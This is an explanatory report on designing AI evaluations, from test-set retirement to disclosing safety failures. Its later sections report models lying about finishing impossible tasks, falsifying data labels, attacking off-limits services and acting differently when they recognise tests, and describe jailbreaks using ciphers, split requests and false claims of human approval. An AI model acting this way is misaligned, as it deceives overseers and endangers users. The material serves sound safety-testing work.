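The most reliable way to keep test sets comparable in difficulty is to write all the items together, shuffle them and set some aside before anyone sees a score, much as Kaggle splits its data. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, and the standard error accounts for it. ARC Prize instead matched its ARC-AGI-2 sets so that average human accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. This is better than not matching them, but tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for an AI system.

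### What later audits added to GSM1k

In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new primary-school arithmetic problems designed to match GSM8K, an established public test. It was an early large use of fresh items to test language models. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% for some families of models and hardly at all for others. Because GSM8K's problems and answers were public, contamination could have caused the drops without any repeated scoring.

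Later auditors tried to save effort by rewording old questions, and found that this can mislead in both directions. In one 2026 reanalysis that Opoku and Banahene describe, models with no known contamination scored about 21 points lower on reworded questions from HellaSwag, a common-sense test, because the rewording alone had made the questions harder.

Comparing scores on original and reworded questions can also understate the effect of training on test questions. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on some GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 on rewordings that the models had never seen. The difference is only about 6 points, and they estimate that the comparison misses 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

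They tested five open models on original and reworded questions and found no advantage on the originals that suggested earlier exposure. Given the experiment with planted questions, this is weak evidence that the models had not seen the questions before. Their rule for claiming contamination would also detect a 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

These experiments concern training on test items, but the lesson also applies to adaptive overfitting. A developer who has adjusted a system until it solves a particular problem will probably find that it still solves the problem when reworded, so a fresh item needs new content and a new answer.

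Even new test items may be too familiar in style. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that training data had covered this style of puzzle well. The model could then do well on every new puzzle in that style, and comparing its scores on reused and fresh items would show no gap.

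### When to retire a test

Before developers start using a test, the evaluator should decide when to retire it, because once the test is in use, someone will probably have a reason to keep it. A workable rule for retiring a test has four parts.

1. Set a lifetime limit on reports, counting all developers who can see one another's results.
2. Keep a random reserve of items, and at fixed intervals score the leading system and two or three controls on part of it.
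3. Retire the set when the limit is reached, when the gap left after comparison with the controls exceeds two standard errors, or when items leak.
4. Replace the whole set or a random part of it, never just the items that systems find easy.

Even without overfitting, ten checks have about a 20% chance of raising at least one false alarm. To avoid discarding a good test, the evaluator can confirm an alarm on another part of the reserve.

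The limit on reports determines most of the cost. Suppose each item costs $100 to write and check, so a set of 1,000 costs $100,000. Also assume the evaluator wants to keep the counting bound within 10 points.

| What each report contains | Reports before retirement | Cost of items per report |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 23 | $4,300 |
| A grade from A to E | 10 | $10,000 |
| A score to the nearest 5 points | 5 | $20,000 |
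| The exact score | 2 | $50,000 |

These requirements provide a worst-case guarantee. An evaluator that deals only with human teams, and trusts the evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet that overfitting was mild, can set a much higher submission limit and rely on the reserve to detect overfitting.

The assumed cost of $100 per item is not too high. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues ran 515 test sessions with volunteers, paying $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for every solved task. Basic pay therefore came to between $59,000 and $77,000, and rewards to as much as about $41,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. They began work on the benchmark in late 2021 and released it in early 2025.

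Replacing a test also interrupts the record of progress. One setting of OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had deliberately made the new tasks harder, but a reader who saw only the two scores might think the model had become much worse. An evaluator that wants a continuous record should match the difficulty of the new items to the old ones and score several older systems on both tests.

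Replacing a quarter of the items at a time spreads out the cost of new items and leaves most of the test in place for comparison with earlier results. Each replacement also lets the evaluator check for overfitting by comparing a developer's first score on the new items with its score on the old ones. With 250 new items and 750 old ones, the evaluator could reliably detect a gap of about 8 points for a system that scores around 80%. To detect smaller gaps, it would need to combine first submissions from several rounds of replacement.

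## Deciding what to announce about the test in advance

What an evaluator announces about a test affects what developers choose to work on before they submit anything. The evaluator can publish the topics covered, the weight of each topic, the scoring rule and the pass mark, or keep any of them secret. Jeremy Bentham made the usual argument for secrecy in 1830, saying that if candidates for the civil service couldn't tell which part of a subject the examiners would choose, they would have to learn all of it.

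### Two tasks and a coin toss

Suppose users need a system to do two tasks, A and B. After h hours of work on a task, the system scores 10√h percent on it, so 25 hours gives 50% and 100 hours gives 100%. Each percentage point in the official result is worth $200 to the developer, and each hour of work costs $100. The developer keeps working on a task until another hour would cost more than it is likely to earn.

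| What the evaluator announces | Hours on A | Hours on B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will test only A | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| It will toss a coin and test A or B | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| It will test both and average the scores | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| It will toss a coin, and each point is worth $400 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The coin toss spreads out developers' work but also halves the total, because each hour has only a 50% chance of counting. Doubling the reward would more than offset this, but evaluators rarely control the reward, which usually comes from customers or regulators.

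In this example, averaging both scores has the same effect as the coin toss. An evaluator that can test both tasks should therefore do so and announce it, since a coin toss would only add luck to the result. Keeping the choice secret is useful if the evaluator can't test everything, if the developer dislikes risk, or if the developer knows about tasks that the evaluator doesn't.

### When the evaluator can't test everything

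*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies whether to announce in advance what will be checked, given that police can't watch every road and examiners can't test every topic. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down only there. If they don't know, they slow down everywhere when the risk of a fine is large enough to worry them, and nowhere when it isn't.

The same thing can happen with a test that can cover only five of ten topics. Suppose learning a topic earns the developer $1,000 if the evaluator tests it. When the topics are secret, each has a 50% chance of appearing, so learning one is worth $500 on average.

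| Cost of learning each topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if secret |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 5 | 10 |
| $700 | 5 | 0 |

In Lazear's analysis, secrecy therefore works better than announcing the exact requirements when developers can learn cheaply, but worse when learning is expensive. The cost of testing matters too. If an evaluator can afford to test eight topics instead of five and keeps its choice secret, learning a topic is worth $800 on average, which is enough to make the second developer learn all ten.

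If an evaluator announces a vague list of test topics, a large AI company may be able to prepare for everything on it, while a small team might give up. An evaluator that tests both could announce a short list of essential topics and keep the rest of the test unannounced.

### Hiding the weights from a developer who dislikes risk

Developers often know which tasks they can easily improve, and evaluators often don't. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models this with an employer who wants balanced work on two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. The worker's pay rises linearly with measured performance on each task.

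They prove that no announced weights can get both kinds of worker (those who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier) to work on both tasks, even if the employer lets workers choose from a menu of terms. To get someone to work on a task that is 20% harder for them, the employer has to pay 20% more for it. But a worker who finds that task easier would choose the same terms and work only on that task.

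The employer can instead promise to toss a coin, after the work is done, to decide which task earns more. A worker who did only the easier task might then earn almost nothing, so a risk-averse worker insures against the coin by doing some of both. In the simplest version, only the task chosen by the coin counts, and the gap between the worker's efforts on the two tasks is

ln λ/(rβ),

where λ is how many times as costly the harder task is, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and β is the pay per unit of performance. The table applies this to λ = 1.2 and β = 1.

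| Scheme | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Announced equal weights | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss, worker indifferent to risk | 100% | 0% |
| Coin toss, r = 1 | 71% | 29% |
| Coin toss, r = 5 | 54% | 46% |

Below r = 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task. In the two-task example, the worker had reason to spread the work even without risk aversion, because each extra hour on a task gained less than the last.

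Announced weights do better than the coin toss in this model if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker finds both equally easy or doesn't mind risk much, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough to justify its cost. The result also depends on straight-line pay, and Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that with more complicated pay rules, an announced scheme could match the coin toss at lower cost.

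An AI evaluator could easily use such a rule by announcing that the official result will be the lower of the two scores. This gives the developer a reason to work on both tasks, whatever its attitude to risk. In the two-task example, the developer would again spend 25 hours on each. The drawback is that the lower score tends to understate the system's accuracy because of chance. If a system is 70% accurate on both tasks and each has 100 items, its official result would average about 67%.

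Announced weights have also caused problems in practice. U.S. News ranks American law schools by a published formula. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that schools cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test scores and created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. However, hiding the weights wouldn't have removed the incentive to create those jobs, because schools would still have known that employment counted.

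### Grades, rivals and the decision to take part

An evaluator that publishes results also has to decide beforehand whether to report exact scores or grades. Apart from their statistical effects, grades can change how hard developers work. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) considers students who care mainly about their class rank and whose scores depend partly on luck.

Suppose a strong developer scores 85% if it works hard and 75% if it doesn't, while a weaker rival scores 70% or 60%. With exact scores, the strong developer comes first either way and has no reason to work hard. If scores of 80% and up earn an A and scores from 60% to 79% earn a B, the strong developer has to work hard to stay ahead. But the weaker developer has no reason to, because it gets a B either way. An evaluator that wants to motivate both would need another grade boundary and enough randomness in the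 scores that the weaker developer sometimes catches up.

Dubey and Geanakoplos find that coarse grades are often best when abilities differ widely. When abilities are similar, the best level of detail depends on which parts of the score range effort affects. The best choice can also reverse when developers care about something other than rank, such as showing a customer an improvement that doesn't change the grade.

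"Grading Exams: 100, 99, 98, … or A, B, C?" finds that fixed grade boundaries motivate students better than awarding a fixed number of A's, provided that students' scores are independent. AI models often fail on the same items, so their scores are probably not independent. An unexpectedly hard set of items would lower everyone's grades under fixed boundaries but not under a ranking.

If testing is voluntary, an evaluator also needs developers to take part. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) argue that exact grades discourage middling candidates, who would rather go without a certificate than advertise a middling score. A pass-fail grade gives them the same label as better candidates, so more of them apply, and the public can end up better informed as a result. This argument applies only to what the evaluator publishes, so the evaluator can still give developers more detail in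 private.

### Tests of things the evaluator hasn't thought of

AI companies often know their systems' weaknesses better than evaluators do. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues ask whether an evaluator who doesn't know what those weaknesses are can still get a company to work on them.

In one model, the evaluator knows about only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it instead keeps the list secret, draws one task from it at random and reports the score on that task, the developer's best plan is to do well on average across everything it thinks might be on the list. For example, a developer that knows its system gives poor medical advice has a reason to fix the problem if it thinks the evaluator might test medical advice, even if the evaluator has only coding and mathematics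 tasks.

The test's effect depends mainly on keeping the task list secret. The developer in this model cares only about its average result, so drawing one task at random from a published list would have the same effect as averaging the whole list. With a secret list, the evaluator is in effect bluffing about how much it can test. If the developer correctly guesses that the list contains only coding and mathematics, it won't fix its bad medical advice.

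Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most 4B × TV, where B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on one task, and TV is the share of the developer's guess that would have to move to match the tasks that matter. If scores can range from 0 to 100%, the bound guarantees nothing once TV reaches a quarter. An evaluator can't easily measure what a developer believes, so it can't tell whether the bound guarantees anything.

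Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. In the repeated version, the evaluator draws k tasks each round and the developer sees which ones. If N tasks matter and the developer starts with a good guess, the bound after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N). The table uses N = 400, ten rounds and task scores with a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Tasks drawn each round | Standard error of one round's score | Bound on the loss after ten rounds |
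|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 15 points | 36 points |
| 32 | 5 points | No guarantee |

An evaluator therefore can't get both a precise score and lasting uncertainty from the same list. Truong and colleagues recommend changing the list as the evaluator learns what it has missed, for example from incident reports or audits of the topics covered. New tasks from the same narrow source wouldn't help, because the developer could still learn what that source leaves out.

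They also give a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but evaluators shouldn't use it as it stands. If the evaluator corrects 10% of its list each round, the formula gives about two tasks per round in this example, for a standard error of 21 points. The formula gives equal weight to a unit of variance and a unit of loss to society, which few users of a test would accept.

A simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, followed the same pattern. The researchers used the results of 48 AI systems to group 400 test items by eight underlying skills, then let a simulated evaluator see only the 90 items that didn't involve four of those skills. Over 200 rounds without corrections, the simulated developer steadily specialised in what the evaluator could test. With corrections, the loss rose and then fell. The losses were at most around 0.006, which is small compared with the systems'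 average scores of very roughly 0.25 to 0.55 in the one-round simulation. Because the developer was simulated, the results don't show how companies would respond to a secret list.

Keeping everything secret would also make it hard for outsiders to trust the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong and several of the same colleagues suggest that evaluators keep questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. One of their models is the SAT, an American university admissions test whose organisers publish detailed specifications but keep the live questions secret. The SAT is a good precedent for hiding questions but a much weaker one for hiding thresholds, because a developer that fails needs to know what standard it missed.

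### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has spent years deciding how much to reveal about its annual test of large banks. It uses statistical models to estimate how each bank would cope with a hypothetical severe recession, and the results affect how much capital the bank must hold.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse what happens if a bank regulator publishes its stress-test models. If a model predicts losses of 2% on a kind of loan that would really lose 4%, banks can buy more of those loans and look safer than they are. But if the regulator keeps its models secret, a bank that doesn't know how they treat loans to small businesses may stop making those loans for fear of failing the test. An AI developer could react similarly to a secret rule about dangerous chemistry answers, by making its system refuse ordinary chemistry homework.

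The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier. Even so, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be better than none, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a shortage of capital does little damage. The 2017 version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* adds that complete secrecy is a mistake if the regulator can set the standard but is very uncertain about the banks, probably because no single standard would then suit them all. AI evaluators can often set the standard too, but are very uncertain about the systems they test.

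Until 2018, the Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms. From 2019, it released more about some equations and variables, with illustrations on made-up loan portfolios, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for public comment on the models and proposed disclosing much more about them. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* explains that it would publish their equations, variables, assumptions and reasoning. The public could also comment on each year's recession scenarios and on important changes to the models, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm.

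The proposals' stated aims are transparency and public accountability, but Hintze (2026) also traces them to a 2024 lawsuit that blamed opaque models for volatile results. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects publication to make the test fairer and more effective, but said she was disappointed that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

The main objection to publishing the official models is the gaming that Leitner and Williams describe. Publication could also lead banks to copy the models, including their mistakes, and a formal comment process could make those mistakes slower to fix.

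In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalized that year's scenarios with few changes from its proposal. It kept the banks' current capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. The 2026 test would mostly use the previous year's models, according to its *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026). The wider disclosure plan was still under debate, so it had produced no evidence about whether banks would game fully published models.

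The Federal Reserve's bank stress test is only loosely comparable to AI evaluation. A bank with the test's models, the scenario and its own accounts could estimate its result in advance. A developer that knows an AI evaluator's scoring rule still can't estimate its score without the hidden items, so publishing the rule reveals much less. Banks also can't easily avoid the Federal Reserve's test, whereas many AI developers can decline an evaluation whose rules they don't trust. Both differences favour more openness about scoring rules in AI. Faster iteration favours less openness, because a bank gets one result a year, while an AI agent could try hundreds of changes in a week if the evaluator let it.

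### Crowding just above the pass mark

Announcing a pass mark motivates developers mainly when they are just below it. If the pass mark is 70%, a developer at 68% has a strong reason to improve, but one at 90% gains nothing from reaching 95%, and one at 40% may give up. If developers work until they pass and then stop, many scores will be just above 70%.

That crowding reflects both real improvement and luck. The table shows the chance that a developer who makes no improvements will pass a 100-item test with a 70% pass mark, given either one attempt or up to three, each with fresh items.

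| True ability | Passes one test | Passes at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 17% | 43% |
| 68% | 38% | 76% |
| 75% | 90% | 99.9% |

Fresh items prevent adaptive overfitting, but they don't stop a developer from retaking the test until it passes by chance. An evaluator that sees a cluster of results just above the pass mark should therefore retest those systems on fresh items and use only the new results.

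A secret pass mark would reduce the crowding. If developers know only that it lies between 60% and 80%, with every value equally likely, each extra point in that range raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points. But developers would have little information for deciding whether to enter, and one that failed might suspect the evaluator of choosing the mark after seeing the scores. The evaluator could prevent that suspicion by giving the mark to an independent party before testing begins.

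It is usually better to publish the pass mark and set it high enough to allow for luck. If users need a true ability of 70%, a 100-item test could require a score of 78%, which a system at exactly 70% would reach less than 5% of the time. Many good systems near the boundary would also fail, since one with a true ability of 75% would pass only about 29% of the time. With 1,000 items, the evaluator could lower the pass mark to 72.5% and have about the same protection against lucky passes.

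### What to publish

| Part of the test | Usual choice | When to hold something back |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Publish the full range | The evaluator can test only some of them, and developers can afford to prepare for all |
| Weights | Publish them, or count the lowest topic score | Developers dislike risk and would neglect topics that are harder for them |
| Scoring rule | Publish it with a few marked examples | The code contains hidden items, or shows how to cheat |
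| Pass mark | Publish it, with an allowance for luck | Many developers stop improving as soon as they pass |

Even an evaluator that can't test every topic should normally publish the full list and keep secret which ones it will draw. For a test of a medical chatbot, it could list twenty areas of medicine and say that it will choose eight. The developer then knows that children's doses and emergencies might both come up, so it can't safely ignore either. The evaluator should give no more detail than that, because Gallego found that models wrote special code for hidden settings when the task descriptions named them.

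If the evaluator suspects that its list misses important weaknesses, it can also say that part of the test covers unlisted problems. Developers will believe this more readily if those items sometimes reveal something new. If the evaluator states how much of the score those items make up, perhaps 20%, a small team could judge whether the rest of the test is still worth preparing for.

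## Reporting safety failures to the developer who must fix them

If a leaderboard operator keeps item-level results private, the developer loses some engineering time, but if a safety evaluator does so, a dangerous fault may remain in a product that people are using. For example, if a chatbot explains how to make a poison whenever the request is in a simple cipher, the developer won't know from an overall score of 94% to look at ciphers.

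Handing over every failing case creates a different problem. Suppose the evaluator found the cipher fault with 20 prompts and sends the developer all of them. The developer could change how the system handles ciphers, or train it to refuse those 20 prompts and close variants. Either version would pass a retest on the same prompts. Training on 20 examples can produce either result, so the developer may not know which repair it has made.

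Failures that remain after a repair also matter more in safety testing than in a ranking. If a repair misses one prompt in twenty, an average score hardly changes, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works.

### Rejecting a system or training it on the test

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a developer spoils a safety test much less by using it to reject systems than by training on its results. In its example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims the developer didn't intend. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned systems fail. For 1,000 systems, the numbers are as follows:

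| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Systems built | 100 | 900 |
| Systems that pass the test | 90 | 90 |

If the developer throws away every system that fails and tries another idea at random, half of the systems that pass are aligned. The developer has to build five or six systems, on average, to get one pass.

The developer could instead train the system with a penalty for failing the test. The post assumes that a small change is enough to make a misaligned system pass. Training would probably make that change and leave the misalignment in place. Nearly every system would then pass, but only 10% would be aligned. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the post acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement, because nobody can be sure which change training will make.

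The post compares this to someone who wants to give money to a French speaker and looks for one by asking strangers to translate a sentence. This test stops working if a poster round the corner shows the sentence in advance, because anyone can look up the translation.

A developer who gets only a "fail" from an evaluator knows to try something else, while one who gets the failing transcripts can train on them. In practice, developers fall between these two cases because they use earlier results to choose their next idea. According to the post, this can cause overfitting, but probably much less than training on the test would. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies support that for human developers.

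The argument helps little if aligned systems are rare and tests are poor. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and they are twice as likely as the others to pass a test, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. If the tests' errors were independent, a system would have to pass seven of them to raise that chance above 50%. Tests that use similar prompts probably miss the same failures, so an evaluator would need more than seven.

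A reader of the post raised a more serious difficulty. The calculation assumes that each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. But alignment may be easy, so that most ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The table shows the chance that the first system to pass is aligned.

| First system to pass | Ideas work independently | All ideas work or none does |
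|---|---|---|
| The first one tested | 50% | 50% |
| The second | 50% | 10% |
| The third | 50% | 1% |

In the last column, each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so a later pass is probably a test error. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many versions the developer has already rejected, including any that failed the developer's own tests. The post's reply was that some ideas would probably fail even if alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

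*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* objects to a sharp line between training and testing. It argues that ordinary training objectives already have some connection with alignment, so there is no untouched starting point to protect, and that developers should train on some measures and hold others in reserve. Suppose 90% of aligned systems pass the evaluation, and training on some of the evaluator's cases raises both the share of systems that are aligned and the share of misaligned systems that pass from 10% to 30%. Then 56% of the systems that pass are aligned, up from 50%, and the developer needs about two attempts to get a pass instead of five or six. If 60% of misaligned systems learned to pass, only 39% of passing systems would be aligned.

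Disclosing failures is worthwhile if training on them fixes the system faster than it spoils the test. An evaluator can help keep the test useful by disclosing some failures and saving others for the retest.

### What government testers told OpenAI and Anthropic

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, test AI companies' safeguards before and after release. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its faults. UK AISI does it partly to inform governments about AI's risks and partly to help developers secure their systems, so it has to tell developers what went wrong.

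OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a case of full and immediate disclosure. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a user's behalf. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first, but CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It would have made no sense for CAISI to withhold details to protect a future test.

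From May to August 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week to work on safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies and how it trained its classifiers (programs that flag harmful content).

OpenAI used the same set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests, to improve its monitoring and then to measure it. That measurement shows whether the known attacks still work, but provides little evidence about new ones. UK AISI's continued attacks provide better evidence about those. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker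 before they found one.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between Anthropic and both institutes. The testers got past early versions of Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the vulnerability to false claims of human review. When the testers found a universal jailbreak that encoded whole conversations, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address that entire class of attack.

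These repairs show the difference between fixing a case and fixing its cause. Full disclosure didn't prevent the broader repair and may have made it possible, since engineers have to see how an attack works before they can redesign against it. Anthropic doesn't report how often either kind of attack succeeded before and after the changes, so readers can't tell from its account how much more broadly the redesign worked.

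Both companies also gave the testers information that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic let them see classifier scores as they worked, and OpenAI showed them the reasoning of its internal monitoring models. So the testers, rather than the developers, used repeated scores to improve their attempts. OpenAI notes that some of the resulting failures would be much harder for outsiders to find.

The two companies chose what to publish about their own safeguards. NIST also credits the testing with concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a rare measurement of a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The Institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The comparison doesn't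 separate the effect of disclosed failures from that of the developers' other changes.

### Retests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI to retest had a configuration problem, so UK AISI couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked. Other outside testers' verified high-severity jailbreaks no longer worked on the launch version, but OpenAI already knew about those attacks. Before a retest begins, the evaluator should run a few simple checks to confirm that it has the configuration users will get.

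OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by repeating jailbreaks from earlier testing and running new rounds with its latest automated attackers (*Safety overview*, 2026). An evaluator needs both kinds of test, because old attacks show whether a known fault has returned and new ones show whether the fix works beyond the cases that prompted it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more detail on the second kind. Half the prompts in a fixed set of jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. The company also tested whether Astra respects restrictions. The table compares it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum reasoning effort.

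| What the system did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to work around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained on their cases. It developed the third after a security incident at Hugging Face that centrally involved problems from the same hacking benchmark. Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general, but OpenAI says it built no training exercises to imitate this test or the incident. The improvement is therefore some evidence that the repair was broad.

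UK AISI then built a different test of a similar weakness. Astra had to solve difficult simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether using the internet was allowed, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500. Every target was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

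The two evaluators' tests differ too much to compare their rates directly. But a system that never attacked OpenAI's planted service did attack other forbidden targets when UK AISI changed the situation. OpenAI warns that a zero on its test doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary. An evaluator checking a repair should therefore repeat the old kind of case and also write some with a new setting and a new temptation.

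### Systems that notice they are being tested

A safety score can also improve because the system has become better at recognising tests. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises the test in 20% of runs, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 8%. If a later version recognises the test in 70% of runs, the measured rate will fall to 3%, although the system is just as dangerous in use.

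Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, has found increasing signs of such awareness in the reasoning that OpenAI's models write before answering. At least moderate awareness of an alignment test appeared in 11.7% of samples from GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% from GPT-5.4 and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. In Apollo's later tests at a high reasoning setting, the share was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.1% for Astra. Astra's share was 50.6% at the maximum setting.

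Astra's behaviour in those tests looked much better than its predecessor's. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days with it.

Tests can still reveal faults in a model that is aware of being tested. GPT-5.5 lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4, even though it was more aware of being tested.

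OpenAI tested Astra by replaying 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks and counting actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Astra received 34 such flags, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of recognising a test, the reduction was about 57%, so visible test awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The check can't rule out awareness that a model never writes down.

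This matters for disclosure because failing transcripts also show what the evaluator's tests look like. If the transcripts all use the same invented company and the same style of email, a developer that trains on them may teach its system to behave well in messages from that company. Apollo's results don't show that disclosed failures caused the rise in awareness, but changing names, formats and settings for the retest is an easy precaution.

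### Splitting sixty failures

Suppose an evaluator finds 60 failures in an assistant that can chat and use websites. The following procedure gives the developer enough to work on and leaves the evaluator something to test with.

1. Save the failing version and run every case on it several times.
2. Sort the failures by what seems to cause them.
3. Explain each type to the developer and send the full transcripts of a random half of its cases.
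4. Keep the other half, and write some harmless requests that resemble them.
5. After the repair, run the kept cases and the harmless requests on both the old and new versions.
6. Tell the developer only which types passed.

The evaluator should sort failures by cause, because the developer has to fix the causes. Ten questions about poisons may have nothing in common except their subject, while a question about poisons and one about burglary may both get past the system's safeguards because they are written in cipher. Within each type, the evaluator should choose at random which failures to disclose and which to keep for retesting, to avoid disclosing the clearest cases and retesting on the strangest.

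The table applies this to the 60 failures. Its last column shows how many failures of each type could remain after the repair even if the new version passes every kept case.

| Type of failure | Found | Disclosed | Kept | Share that could survive (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in a cipher | 20 | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| False claim that a human has approved the request | 12 | 6 | 6 | 39% |
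| Request split over several messages | 10 | 5 | 5 | 45% |
| Request disguised as fiction | 8 | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Request in a rarely tested language | 8 | 4 | 4 | 53% |
| Assistant sends the user's password to another website | 2 | 2 | 0 | No retest yet |

If a share s of the cipher failures remains, the new version passes all ten kept cases with probability (1 − s)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when s is 26%. An evaluator who sees ten passes can therefore rule out a repair that does almost nothing, but can't conclude that the fault is gone. If one cipher failure in ten remains, the new version still has a 35% chance of passing all ten cases.

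| Kept cases, all passed | Share that could survive (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a repair that leaves one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | 10% | 4% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

These shares cover only requests that made the old version fail. If one in five harmful cipher requests originally succeeded, and up to 26% of those still do, up to about 5% of all such requests could succeed after the repair. The kept cases must also be independent, so ten versions of one message in the same cipher should count as roughly one.

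An evaluator that needs a stronger result can write more requests of each type and keep those that reliably make the old version fail. If one in five does, it would have to try about 100 new cipher requests to add 20 failures, which would bring the number withheld to 30 and the limit down to 10%. The evaluator can also disclose fewer cases when the cause is obvious. If four cipher transcripts are enough for the developer to see the fault, the evaluator can withhold the other 16, for a limit of 17%.

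Evaluators also have to retest the old version, because AI systems often answer the same request differently each time. If each of the four fiction cases fails in only 30% of runs, an unrepaired system has a 24% chance of passing all four when each is run once. Running each case five times reduces the chance of passing every run to less than 0.1%. The extra runs make it easier to tell whether those four cases are fixed, but they don't test other requests of the same type.

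The harmless requests show whether a repair is too broad. A developer could pass the cipher cases by making the system refuse every message in cipher, including a child's puzzle. If the old version helped with 19 of 20 harmless puzzles and the new one helps with 4, the repair has introduced a new fault.

Reporting only the result for each type reveals far less about the withheld cases than reporting the result for each case would. But when the system fails on a type again, the developer may need another transcript to see why. The evaluator should then disclose one and replace that case in the test.

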